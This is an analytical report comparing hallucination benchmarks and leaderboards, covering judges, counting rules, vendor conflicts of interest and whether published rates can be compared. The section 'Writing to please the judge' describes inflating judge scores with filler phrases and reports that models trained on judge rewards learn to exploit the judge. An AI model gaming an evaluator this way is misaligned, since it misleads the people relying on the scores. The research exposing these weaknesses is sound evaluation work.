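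Google made the same choice for FACTS Parametric, its benchmark of closed-book questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times and the leaderboard averages the grades. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 produced the same rankings, so Google kept the simpler method. Repeating one judge evens out random variation in its verdicts but not its bias. A single judge is easier to defend here than in FACTS Grounding because it only has to compare a short answer with a known correct one, which leaves little room for the judge's own preferences.

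### Writing to please the judge

A model can also gain an advantage by writing in a style that a judge tends to pass. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for phrases that were common in highly scored summaries. They found "the document discusses", which contains no claim, and added it to other summaries. They also tried adding the claim that the summary's information was in the document.

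In one example, a summary giving the PlayStation 4's British release date scored 0.33 on AlignScore, and 0.76 with the assertion added. A claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 on MiniCheck when the researchers added "The document discusses." The researchers picked these examples because they were striking. On average, adding a phrase raised the scores of four automatic measures, including SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. The phrases scored even higher without any summary.

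When Ramprasad and Wallace appended a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary, most of the measures also gave it a higher score, although the original error was still there. They didn't test HHEM, which could have the same weakness because it too gives a whole summary one score.

GPT-4o mini, the prompted judge in the study, hardly responded to the added phrases. Its weakness was relying on prior knowledge instead of the document. When a document contradicted common knowledge, it rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. When the document was accurate, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. A model might therefore be penalised less often for adding well-known facts to a summary than for adding obscure ones.

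If developers use a judge's score as the reward in training, the model tends to learn whatever raises the score, so it can exploit the judge's weaknesses without anyone intending to cheat. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models trained for faithfulness in this way learn to copy the source, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. It also cites findings that rewards based only on avoiding errors favour short answers with less detail.

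To find out whether such training has made a model more faithful, an evaluator should use a different judge and preferably some human labels, because the second judge could miss the same errors as the first.

### Who runs the leaderboards

Both operators have a commercial interest in the results. Vectara's leaderboard advertises HHEM, whose latest version is available only on the company's platform. High hallucination rates also make a detector seem more necessary. Tamber and colleagues are open about the connection. They write that Vectara developed the leaderboard because many of its customers were worried about hallucinations.

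This gives Vectara a reason to overstate the problem, or its detector's accuracy, but no obvious reason to favour one company's models. HHEM isn't a chatbot and doesn't appear in the ranking. It could still favour some models by accident. For example, if another model wrote part of HHEM's training data, HHEM might have learned to score that model's style more highly. Vectara keeps the training data confidential, so outsiders can't rule this out.

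Vectara's best safeguards against favouritism are on its older and smaller tests, the original leaderboard and FaithJudge, where outsiders can check the judging. Vectara researchers have also published results that reflect badly on HHEM. Outsiders can't check the current main leaderboard for favouritism, because its articles are private and its judge is proprietary.

Google's conflict of interest is more direct, because it ranks its own Gemini models and uses Gemini as a judge. To counter this, in 2024 it added judges from two competitors and published each judge's scores. Those scores are reassuring, because GPT-4o gave all three Gemini models higher averages over both halves of the test than it gave its own responses or Claude's. Without the Gemini judge, the same two Gemini models would still have taken the top two places on the leaderboard.

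The current version has one outside judge instead of two, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives only the combined grounding scores. The four highest belong to models from Google and OpenAI, the companies whose models act as judges, but self-preference probably doesn't explain this. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, and the best Claude model scored 62.1%. For self-preference alone to account for that gap, GPT-5 would have needed a 15-point bonus from its own verdicts, several times what the 2024 table suggests. A 2-point bonus could still change the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both judges and scored 0.3 points apart.

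Google's other safeguards are the private half of the requests, the published judging prompts and the filter for evasive answers. Kaggle, which runs the evaluations, belongs to Google. Google also wrote the rules and chose the judges, and a company can gain from those choices even if every judge is impartial. Publishing the Gemini and GPT-5 verdicts separately would at least let outsiders repeat the 2024 comparison on current models.

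## How the task and the counting rule change the rate

Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions in one test and had a hallucination rate of 88% in another. Both figures are correct. The tests use different tasks and divide the errors by different totals, and either difference can change a rate more than switching models would.

### Different tasks under the same judge

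FaithJudge uses one judge, o3-mini, for four sets of tasks, so its results show how much a rate can vary when the judge stays the same. Tamber and colleagues published results for 12 models. The table shows how many responses the judge flagged for six of those models, with the size of each set in brackets.

| Model | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | Answers to questions (139) | Descriptions of data (150) | Overall rate |
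|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 13 | 19 | 16.0% |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 37 | 17.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 20 | 13 | 35 | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 | 28.4% |
| All 12 models | 39.8% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 18.7% | 15.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 77 of the 150 descriptions of data (51.3%) but in only 19 of the 150 RAGTruth summaries (12.7%). Each description is based on a business's Yelp record, which consists of data fields. A model can stay close to an article's wording when summarizing it, but it has to compose most sentences about a record itself, and Llama 3.1 8B may have done this badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the records than on the articles.

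The judge probably didn't cause the difference, because its balanced accuracy was about 85% on all three RAGTruth tasks. However, it could still have raised more false alarms on one task than on another.

The choice of documents also affects the rate. Both summary columns involve the same task, but the 12 models hallucinated in 10.0% of the RAGTruth summaries and 39.8% of the FaithBench ones. Bao and colleagues had selected the FaithBench articles for their difficulty. Even the RAGTruth rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary documents, because Tamber and colleagues dropped every RAGTruth source for which the annotators had found no hallucination in any of the older models' responses.

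The order of the models also depends on the task. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, tied for second on RAGTruth summaries and came eleventh on descriptions of data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was last on those summaries and fourth on the descriptions. Some of this is chance, since only 12 responses separate first place from last on the summaries. But if the overall rate left out the descriptions, Phi-4 would rise from joint ninth to fifth and Claude would fall from seventh to tenth.

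### Longer and harder documents

Vectara's hallucination rates rose sharply with its second dataset, but Vectara also changed the instruction at the same time, so comparisons within the new dataset are better evidence of how the documents affect the rate. Vectara found that models consistently had higher rates on its high-complexity articles than on its low-complexity ones. Rates also generally rose with length across ten groups of articles, from shortest to longest.

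The rise with length may come from longer summaries, even if models make no more mistakes per sentence. Under Vectara's 20% limit, a 400-word article allows a summary of 80 words and a 4,000-word article allows 800. Suppose every claim has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsupported. A short summary with 8 claims would fail 3.9% of the time, and a long one with 80 claims would fail 33%. The effect would be smaller if models didn't use their full allowance.

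The judge could also contribute to the trend if it raises more false alarms on long texts. Vectara could separate these explanations by reporting the number of claims in each summary and having people check some of the judge's verdicts on long articles.

### Documents, memory and search

FACTS Grounding is one of four tests in a suite from Google. In FACTS Parametric, models answer 2,104 closed-book questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, but Google kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. In FACTS Search, models can use a search engine to answer 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps. One requires adding three boxers' birth years. FACTS Multimodal has roughly 1,500 questions about images.

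These are the scores of seven of the 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, as percentages of accurate responses.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
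| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on Grounding, where it had a document, and 30.6% on Parametric, where it answered from memory. These scores are not directly comparable as measures of reliability, because the Parametric questions are unusually hard and the Grounding judges fail many responses that people consider faithful. Abstentions also count as failures. Opus abstained on 14.0% of the Parametric questions and answered 55.5% incorrectly. On Search, it abstained on 16.9% and answered 9.9% incorrectly.

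Comparing the order of the models on each test is safer. o3 came fourteenth of the 15 on Grounding but fourth on both Parametric and Search. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on Grounding and last on Search. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across all 15 models, the correlation is 0.28 between Grounding and Parametric and 0.04 between Grounding and Search.

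Google's selection of questions for Search probably lowered that second correlation. Google removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching, and chose some groups of questions because earlier Gemini models had failed them even with search. This disadvantages Gemini models, much as FaithBench's selection disadvantages HHEM. Without the three Gemini models, the correlation between Grounding and Search rises to 0.42. All these correlations are rough because there are so few models, but they give little reason to use a Grounding score to predict how often a model will be right from memory or with a search engine.

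On FACTS Multimodal, the counting rule changes which model ranks first. A response is accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the image, common knowledge or a list of facts that people wrote for the question. If only contradictions counted, GPT-5 mini would rank first, with 65.1% of its responses free of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank fifth, with 58.8%. Gemini covers the essential facts more often, so it ranks first when both conditions apply.

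### From claims to responses

Some tests report the share of claims that are unsupported, and others report the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim. If each claim has the same chance c of being unsupported, independently of the others, the expected hallucination rate for responses with n claims is:

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| Share of claims unsupported | Responses with 5 claims | With 20 claims | With 50 claims |
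|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

A low error rate per claim can mean a much higher rate per response. If 1% of claims are wrong, about 18% of responses with 20 claims contain an error. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes a competition to write clinical notes from recordings. The organizers used Google's Gemma 4 31B to check each claim in the notes against a transcript. In seven leading entries, it flagged 0.08% to 0.41% of claims as hallucinations.

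The notes were about 300 words long. If each contained 40 claims, those rates would mean an error in 3% to 15% of notes. A doctor who has to sign the notes needs to know this per-note rate. The organizers counted contradictions separately, and adding them would raise the range to 9% to 27%.

These conversions assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A model that misreads a name may repeat the mistake throughout a summary, and a confusing document can cause several errors at once. When errors cluster, fewer responses contain one for the same claim error rate. Suppose 5% of documents are so confusing that each claim about them has a 20% chance of being wrong, and models make no errors on the rest. Overall, 1% of claims are still wrong, but only 4.9% of responses with 20 claims contain an error, compared with 18.2% if errors were independent.

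Without any assumption about how errors cluster, a 1% claim rate and 20 claims per response are compatible with a response rate from 1% to 20%. The rate is 1% if every error falls in a response whose claims are all wrong, and 20% if no response has more than one error. The figure that assumes independent errors is close to the upper limit, so it is better read as a pessimistic estimate. To find the real rate, an evaluator has to count the responses that contain an error.

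### Three ways to count wrong answers

Closed-book questions usually have one short answer, so counting wrong claims gives the same result as counting wrong responses. The rate still depends on how evaluators treat abstentions. They can divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions, by the questions the model attempted, or by the questions it either got wrong or declined to answer.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* publishes accuracy and abstention rates for Parametric, which are enough to calculate all three hallucination rates. The table gives these three rates for six models, in percent, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets.

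| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 (1) | 50.4 (7) | 19.5 (1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 (2) | 22.4 (1) | 94.1 (13) |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 (3) | 35.7 (3) | 70.0 (5) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3 | 45.1 | 34.6 (5) | 62.8 (11) | 43.4 (2) |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 (9) | 41.8 (5) | 95.6 (15) |
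| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 (12) | 64.5 (12) | 79.9 (6) |

For every 1,000 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 764 correctly and 222 wrongly, and abstained on 14. GPT-5 mini answered 160 correctly and 164 wrongly, and abstained on 676. Gemini ranks second, first or thirteenth among the 15 models, depending on which total the number of wrong answers is divided by.

The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often users will receive a wrong answer. The share of attempts that are wrong shows how far users can trust an answer once they have one. Vectara's rate also counts only attempts, because it leaves out the articles a model declined to summarize. Among the questions a model missed, the share it answered wrongly shows how often it bluffed when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

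That last rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 25. Of the 50 questions it didn't get right, it answered 25 wrongly, so its rate is 25/50, or 50%. A newer version correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the old one abstained. It now has 70 correct answers, the same 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions, so its rate is 25/30, or 83%. The hallucination rate has risen by 33 percentage points, although users receive no more wrong answers than before.

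The other two rates reward caution so strongly that a model could score well by answering only the easiest questions. Plain accuracy has the opposite fault, because it gives models no reason to abstain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that o3 was more accurate than GPT-5, at 57.0% against 55.7%, although GPT-5 was right more often when it attempted an answer.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, because it thought existing tests encouraged guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the accompanying paper, describes the hallucination rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses "when the model does not know the answer". In practice, this means the share of missed questions. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the formula:

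incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

This hallucination rate excludes correct answers. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions. The news site The Decoder correctly interprets the high rate as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. The same calculation on FACTS Parametric gave 94%, so the model rarely abstained on either test, even though the questions were different.

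The main score on AA-Omniscience adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers scores 0. If correct and wrong answers carry equal weight, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

In early November 2026, a different model led on each measure:

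| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate, of missed questions | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The following breakdown assumes that the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which fits Gemini 3 Pro's published figures. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and wrong on about 22%, so its hallucination rate was about 69%. Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

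The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Fable would give about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer might accept that, but someone who acts on the answers without checking them probably wouldn't.

Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which nearly every model could answer, in version 1.1, introduced in October 2026. It warns that most models' net scores fell for this reason, not because the models got worse. The hallucination rate should have changed less. Suppose a model answers 54 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on 6. If 20 of the questions it answered correctly are removed, its net score falls from 14 to −7.5, but its hallucination rate is still 40/46, or 87%. Dividing by missed questions keeps easy questions from diluting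 the rate.

### HalluHard

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test models on conversations in which they have to cite their sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, called seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. For the first three subjects, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a seed question and cites a source for each factual claim.
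2. Another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question. After two of these, the conversation contains three responses.
3. A judge model extracts the claims that have citations, and the researchers sample up to five from each response.
4. The judge searches the web, opens the cited page or PDF, and decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

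One model generated the claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the cited paper exists would have passed this claim.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single one is enough to fail the whole response. The published average therefore combines per-claim rates for three subjects with a per-response rate for programming. These are the rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

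| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

These were the lowest rates for each company's models when the paper appeared in February 2026, but both companies have released newer models since. Search halved Claude's average, bringing it below GPT-5.2's. Claude's programming rate and GPT-5.2's legal rate rose slightly with search, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

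On research questions, search prevented most invented or incorrect references. Claude cited a nonexistent source or got a source's details wrong in 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 28.1% and 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could find but not open.

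HalluHard measures whether a model's claims are faithful to the sources the model chooses, so a true claim counts as hallucinated if the model attaches the wrong source to it. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and where it was published. The high rates without search therefore don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false.

The judge is also imperfect. In ten research responses with more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

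Sampling the same number of claims from each response reduces the advantage of short responses. On the legal questions, the judge extracted 1,267 claims from GPT-5.2's responses without reasoning and 1,477 at its high reasoning setting, but the hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. Counting whole responses instead of claims would have hidden some of this improvement.

The results also show that errors in a conversation aren't independent. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later, and rates rose from turn to turn in the subjects that require citations. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. A test with one question per conversation can't measure either effect.

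The form of the question affects how often a model abstains. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained far more often than they did in long answers. They usually recognized when artworks and papers were invented, but often guessed about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that models have seen just enough about obscure subjects to attempt an answer.

### Hallucination in general

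People often treat one of these rates as a measure of how much a model hallucinates in general. For example, the arrowtsx.dev post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) has the description "GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2". The claim compares their AA-Omniscience rates, 86% and 28%.

The post correctly explains that these rates cover only questions a model couldn't answer, but this undermines the description. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at its launch. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions. GLM-5.2 would have given a third as many wrong answers only if it had been about equally accurate. If its accuracy was 30%, it was wrong on about 20% of all questions, and GPT-5.5 was wrong about 1.9 times as often. GPT-5.5 was more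 likely on this test to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, but that doesn't show how faithfully either model summarizes a document.

Results for a single model are a more direct test of whether one benchmark is enough. Gemini 3 Pro has results on six.

| Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Wrong answers, of all questions | 11.8% |
| Vectara, second version | Summaries flagged, of those written | 13.6% |
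| FACTS Parametric | Wrong answers, of all questions | 22.2% |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses that failed, including evasive ones | 31.0% |
| HalluHard, without search | Claims flagged, or responses in programming | 61.9% |
| AA-Omniscience, first version | Wrong answers, of missed questions | 88% |

Each of these rates depends on how hard the organizers made the test, so none is the model's real hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had rates of around 1% on LongFact, an older test on topics well documented on the web. On HalluHard, versions of GPT-5 had rates from 64.8% to 85.1%.

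A weaker version of the claim is that rates differ between tests, but a model that does well on one will do well on the others. Results within a company's range of models give this some support. On HalluHard without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, at 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%. These results also count against the blog post's argument that very large models hallucinate more because they have learned always to have an answer.

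On FACTS Parametric, however, the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini depends on the measure. Of the questions it failed to get right, GPT-5 mini gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 19.5%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5, so on this measure the post's argument looks right. GPT-5 mini also gave fewer wrong answers in total, because it abstained on two thirds of the questions. But when it did answer, it was wrong half the time, compared with about a third of the time for GPT-5.

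## Whether published numbers can be compared across vendors

Two models' hallucination rates are comparable if one organizer gave both models the same prompts and used the same judge, though the models' settings can still change the rates by more than the difference between them. Rates from different leaderboards aren't comparable, and neither are the rates OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models. Models often rank differently when the task changes, though their ranking can stay the same under a different judge.

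### Two models on one leaderboard

Many leading models have a reasoning setting, which controls how much computation they spend before they answer. In August 2025, GPT-5's hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard was 1.4% at its high setting and 4.9% at its minimal one. That difference of 3.5 percentage points was larger than the 1.3 points between the first and twenty-fifth models in the table.

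Published tables don't always make clear which settings a model was run with. *The FACTS Leaderboard* lists "Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking" at 74.5% on the search test in one table and "Claude 4.5 Sonnet" at 69.8% in another. The difference may come from the reasoning setting, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Google's test of candidate judges has two rows for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same version of the prompt. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 58 of the 320 responses in one row and 16 in the other, so the runs must have differed in some way the labels don't show.

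One name can also cover several versions of a model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. The Gemini 2.5 Pro that came first in Tamber and colleagues' ranking was an experimental release, and a later release under the same name could score higher or lower. Sometimes the public can't use the tested version. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls reports that Meta had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4. Meta denied boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

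The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) ran into the same problem when it asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact had used the models through their APIs, the interfaces for software developers, and had not specified a version of ChatGPT 5 or Grok 4. OpenAI objected that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims.

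Both companies have a point, since most people use the apps. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the charity's articles debunking the claims were already online. Full Fact had seen Grok and one Gemini model correct themselves by citing those articles. The retest therefore doesn't show that Google's website would have given the right answers when the claims were new.

### Answers that change from day to day

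Full Fact has since started a benchmark that puts the same questions to leading models every day. On the project's web page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of repeated answers to 22 questions. People, not a judge model, scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

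Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults included giving outdated facts and presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

An answer can change because the model generates words partly at random, because the company has updated the model, or because a web search returns different pages. The new answer isn't always better. In the earlier trial, Grok wrongly attributed a remark about the UK to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer corrected this but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. Leaderboards that supply fixed documents, such as Vectara's and FACTS Grounding, prevent changes caused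 by different web pages, but not those caused by randomness or model updates.

A leaderboard that tests each prompt once can't show whether a model's errors are persistent or random. Suppose two models each have a hallucination rate of 3% on a set of articles. One fails on the same 3% every time, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any article. After ten runs, the first would still have failed on only 3% of the articles, but the second would have failed at least once on about 26%. The difference matters to a company that plans to process similar documents every day, because rerunning the model could help expose random errors but not persistent ones.

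Google DeepMind built a test of this kind in November 2026, called Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top twelve models each answered between 99.3% and 100% of the questions correctly at least once. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 92.4% correctly every time. A model's score from a single run would normally fall between its at-least-once and every-time scores. The exam doesn't measure faithfulness, and Rojas notes that its scores also depend on how much computation each model uses per answer.

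Random variation affects rates less in a larger test. If a model with a 3.3% rate on Vectara's 7,731 articles wrote all its summaries again, chance would probably move the rate by no more than about 0.4 percentage points. For a 12.5% rate on the 511 tasks in FaithJudge, that margin is nearly 3 points. In Tamber and colleagues' ranking, GPT-4.5 was third with 61 flagged responses and o3-mini was fourth with 64, so another run could easily reverse their order.

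### One model on several leaderboards

The next table compares hallucination rates on the two versions of Vectara's leaderboard with failure rates on FACTS Grounding. The FACTS rates count evasive answers as failures.

| Model | Vectara, August 2025 | Vectara, second version at launch | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | Not listed |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high), 4.9% (minimal) | Over 10% | 30.4% |
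| Gemini 3 Pro | Not yet released | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not yet released | Over 10% | 38.2% |

GPT-5's rate rises from 1.4% to 30.4% across the table, but nothing suggests that the model became less faithful. The documents, instructions, judges and treatment of refusals all differ. Flash-Lite's rate hardly changed between the two Vectara versions, so no single factor would convert old rates to new ones.

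Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's list of the 25 best models but came fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding. These results seem to conflict partly because the two leaderboards tested different models. The FACTS table covers only proprietary models and leaves out the Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM models among Vectara's leaders. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are on both leaderboards, and Vectara reported hallucination rates above 10% for all three. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 13.6% may therefore be unremarkable among the models Google tested.

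Gemini 3 Pro's fourth place is also uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.0%, each with a margin of error of 2.1 points, so their order could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly ahead with 74.2%. The two leaderboards may still disagree about some models, but Gemini 3 Pro's positions on them don't prove that they do.

FaithJudge is even harder to compare with the other leaderboards. Only one of the 12 models in Tamber and colleagues' ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also in the FACTS table. It came first in both, with 7.6% of its responses flagged by FaithJudge and 25.8% failing on FACTS. GPT-3.5 is on both FaithJudge and the old Vectara leaderboard, with a rate of 14.9% on FaithJudge and 1.9% on Vectara. FaithJudge uses more difficult texts and a different judge.

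### From FACTS Grounding v1 to v2

The two versions of FACTS Grounding should be easier to compare because Google kept all the requests and changed only the judges and their prompt. However, no model appears in both published tables, so there is no direct measure of how much the change affected a model's score.

Google's judge test allows an estimate because the three judges from 2024, using the older prompt, and the two current judges, using the new one, all scored the same 320 responses. Averaging each group's verdicts, as the leaderboard does, gives these pass rates.

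| Who judged | All responses passed | Supported responses passed | Unsupported responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 2024 judges | 85.9% | 88.6% | 76.0% |
| 2025 judges | 70.3% | 78.0% | 41.9% |

The new judge panel scores the same responses 15.6 percentage points lower than the old panel, which was too generous. The new panel is too harsh, but it is still an improvement because it separates supported from unsupported responses much better. The drop varies by model, and would be about 11 points for a model whose responses were all supported and larger for a weaker model.

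The best published score fell from 83.6% in 2024 to 74.2% in 2025. If the pass rates in the table applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2024 judges would have given it about 87%. So the best model of 2025 was probably more faithful than the best model of 2024, despite its lower score. The 87% is a rough estimate because judges' error rates vary between models. Google could make a direct comparison by running the new judges on the responses it collected in 2024, which would give nine models a score under both versions.

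### The companies' own figures

AI companies also publish hallucination figures in launch posts and in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The table below covers several releases. For OpenAI's models, the GPT-5.2 figures come from Aigazine, a news site; the GPT-5.5 Instant figures come from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a database of claims; and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from Forlini. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card.

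| Company and model | What the test counts | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Incorrect claims, and responses with a major error, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations | 0.8% of claims, 5.8% of responses |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts | 52.5% fewer than GPT-5.3 Instant |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged an error | 37.3% fewer |
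| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Hallucinations in an internal test | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Factual hallucinations and input hallucinations, separately | Best Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Responses that answer a request and are supported by a document | 69.0% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Correct answers to closed-book questions | 76.4% |

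No two of these companies produced their figures with the same method. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a judge model with web access, so the test measured factuality. Google's FACTS judges compare responses with a supplied document or a known answer. Anthropic's "factual hallucinations" seem to concern statements about the world. Its "input hallucinations" presumably concern material in the prompt, which would make that test closer to a measure of faithfulness.

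FACTS is the only one of these tests with published results for several companies' models under the same conditions. Launch posts can also show competitors' scores side by side, but the same team may not have run all the tests. Forlini reports that OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards.

Even one company's figures for one model can vary widely. The blog post *GPT-5.2* (2025) cites a hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and says it fell when the model could browse the web. The 5.8% that Aigazine reports is probably the rate with browsing. OpenAI's rate for this model ranged from 0.8% to 10.9%, depending on the unit and the use of search. On outside tests, GPT-5.2 failed on 23.8% of FACTS Grounding responses and had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% on HalluHard without search.

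A figure such as "52.5% fewer" can't be compared with any of these because it doesn't include a starting rate. It could describe a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to 0.95%, and a model with a 19% rate would still be unusable for many purposes.

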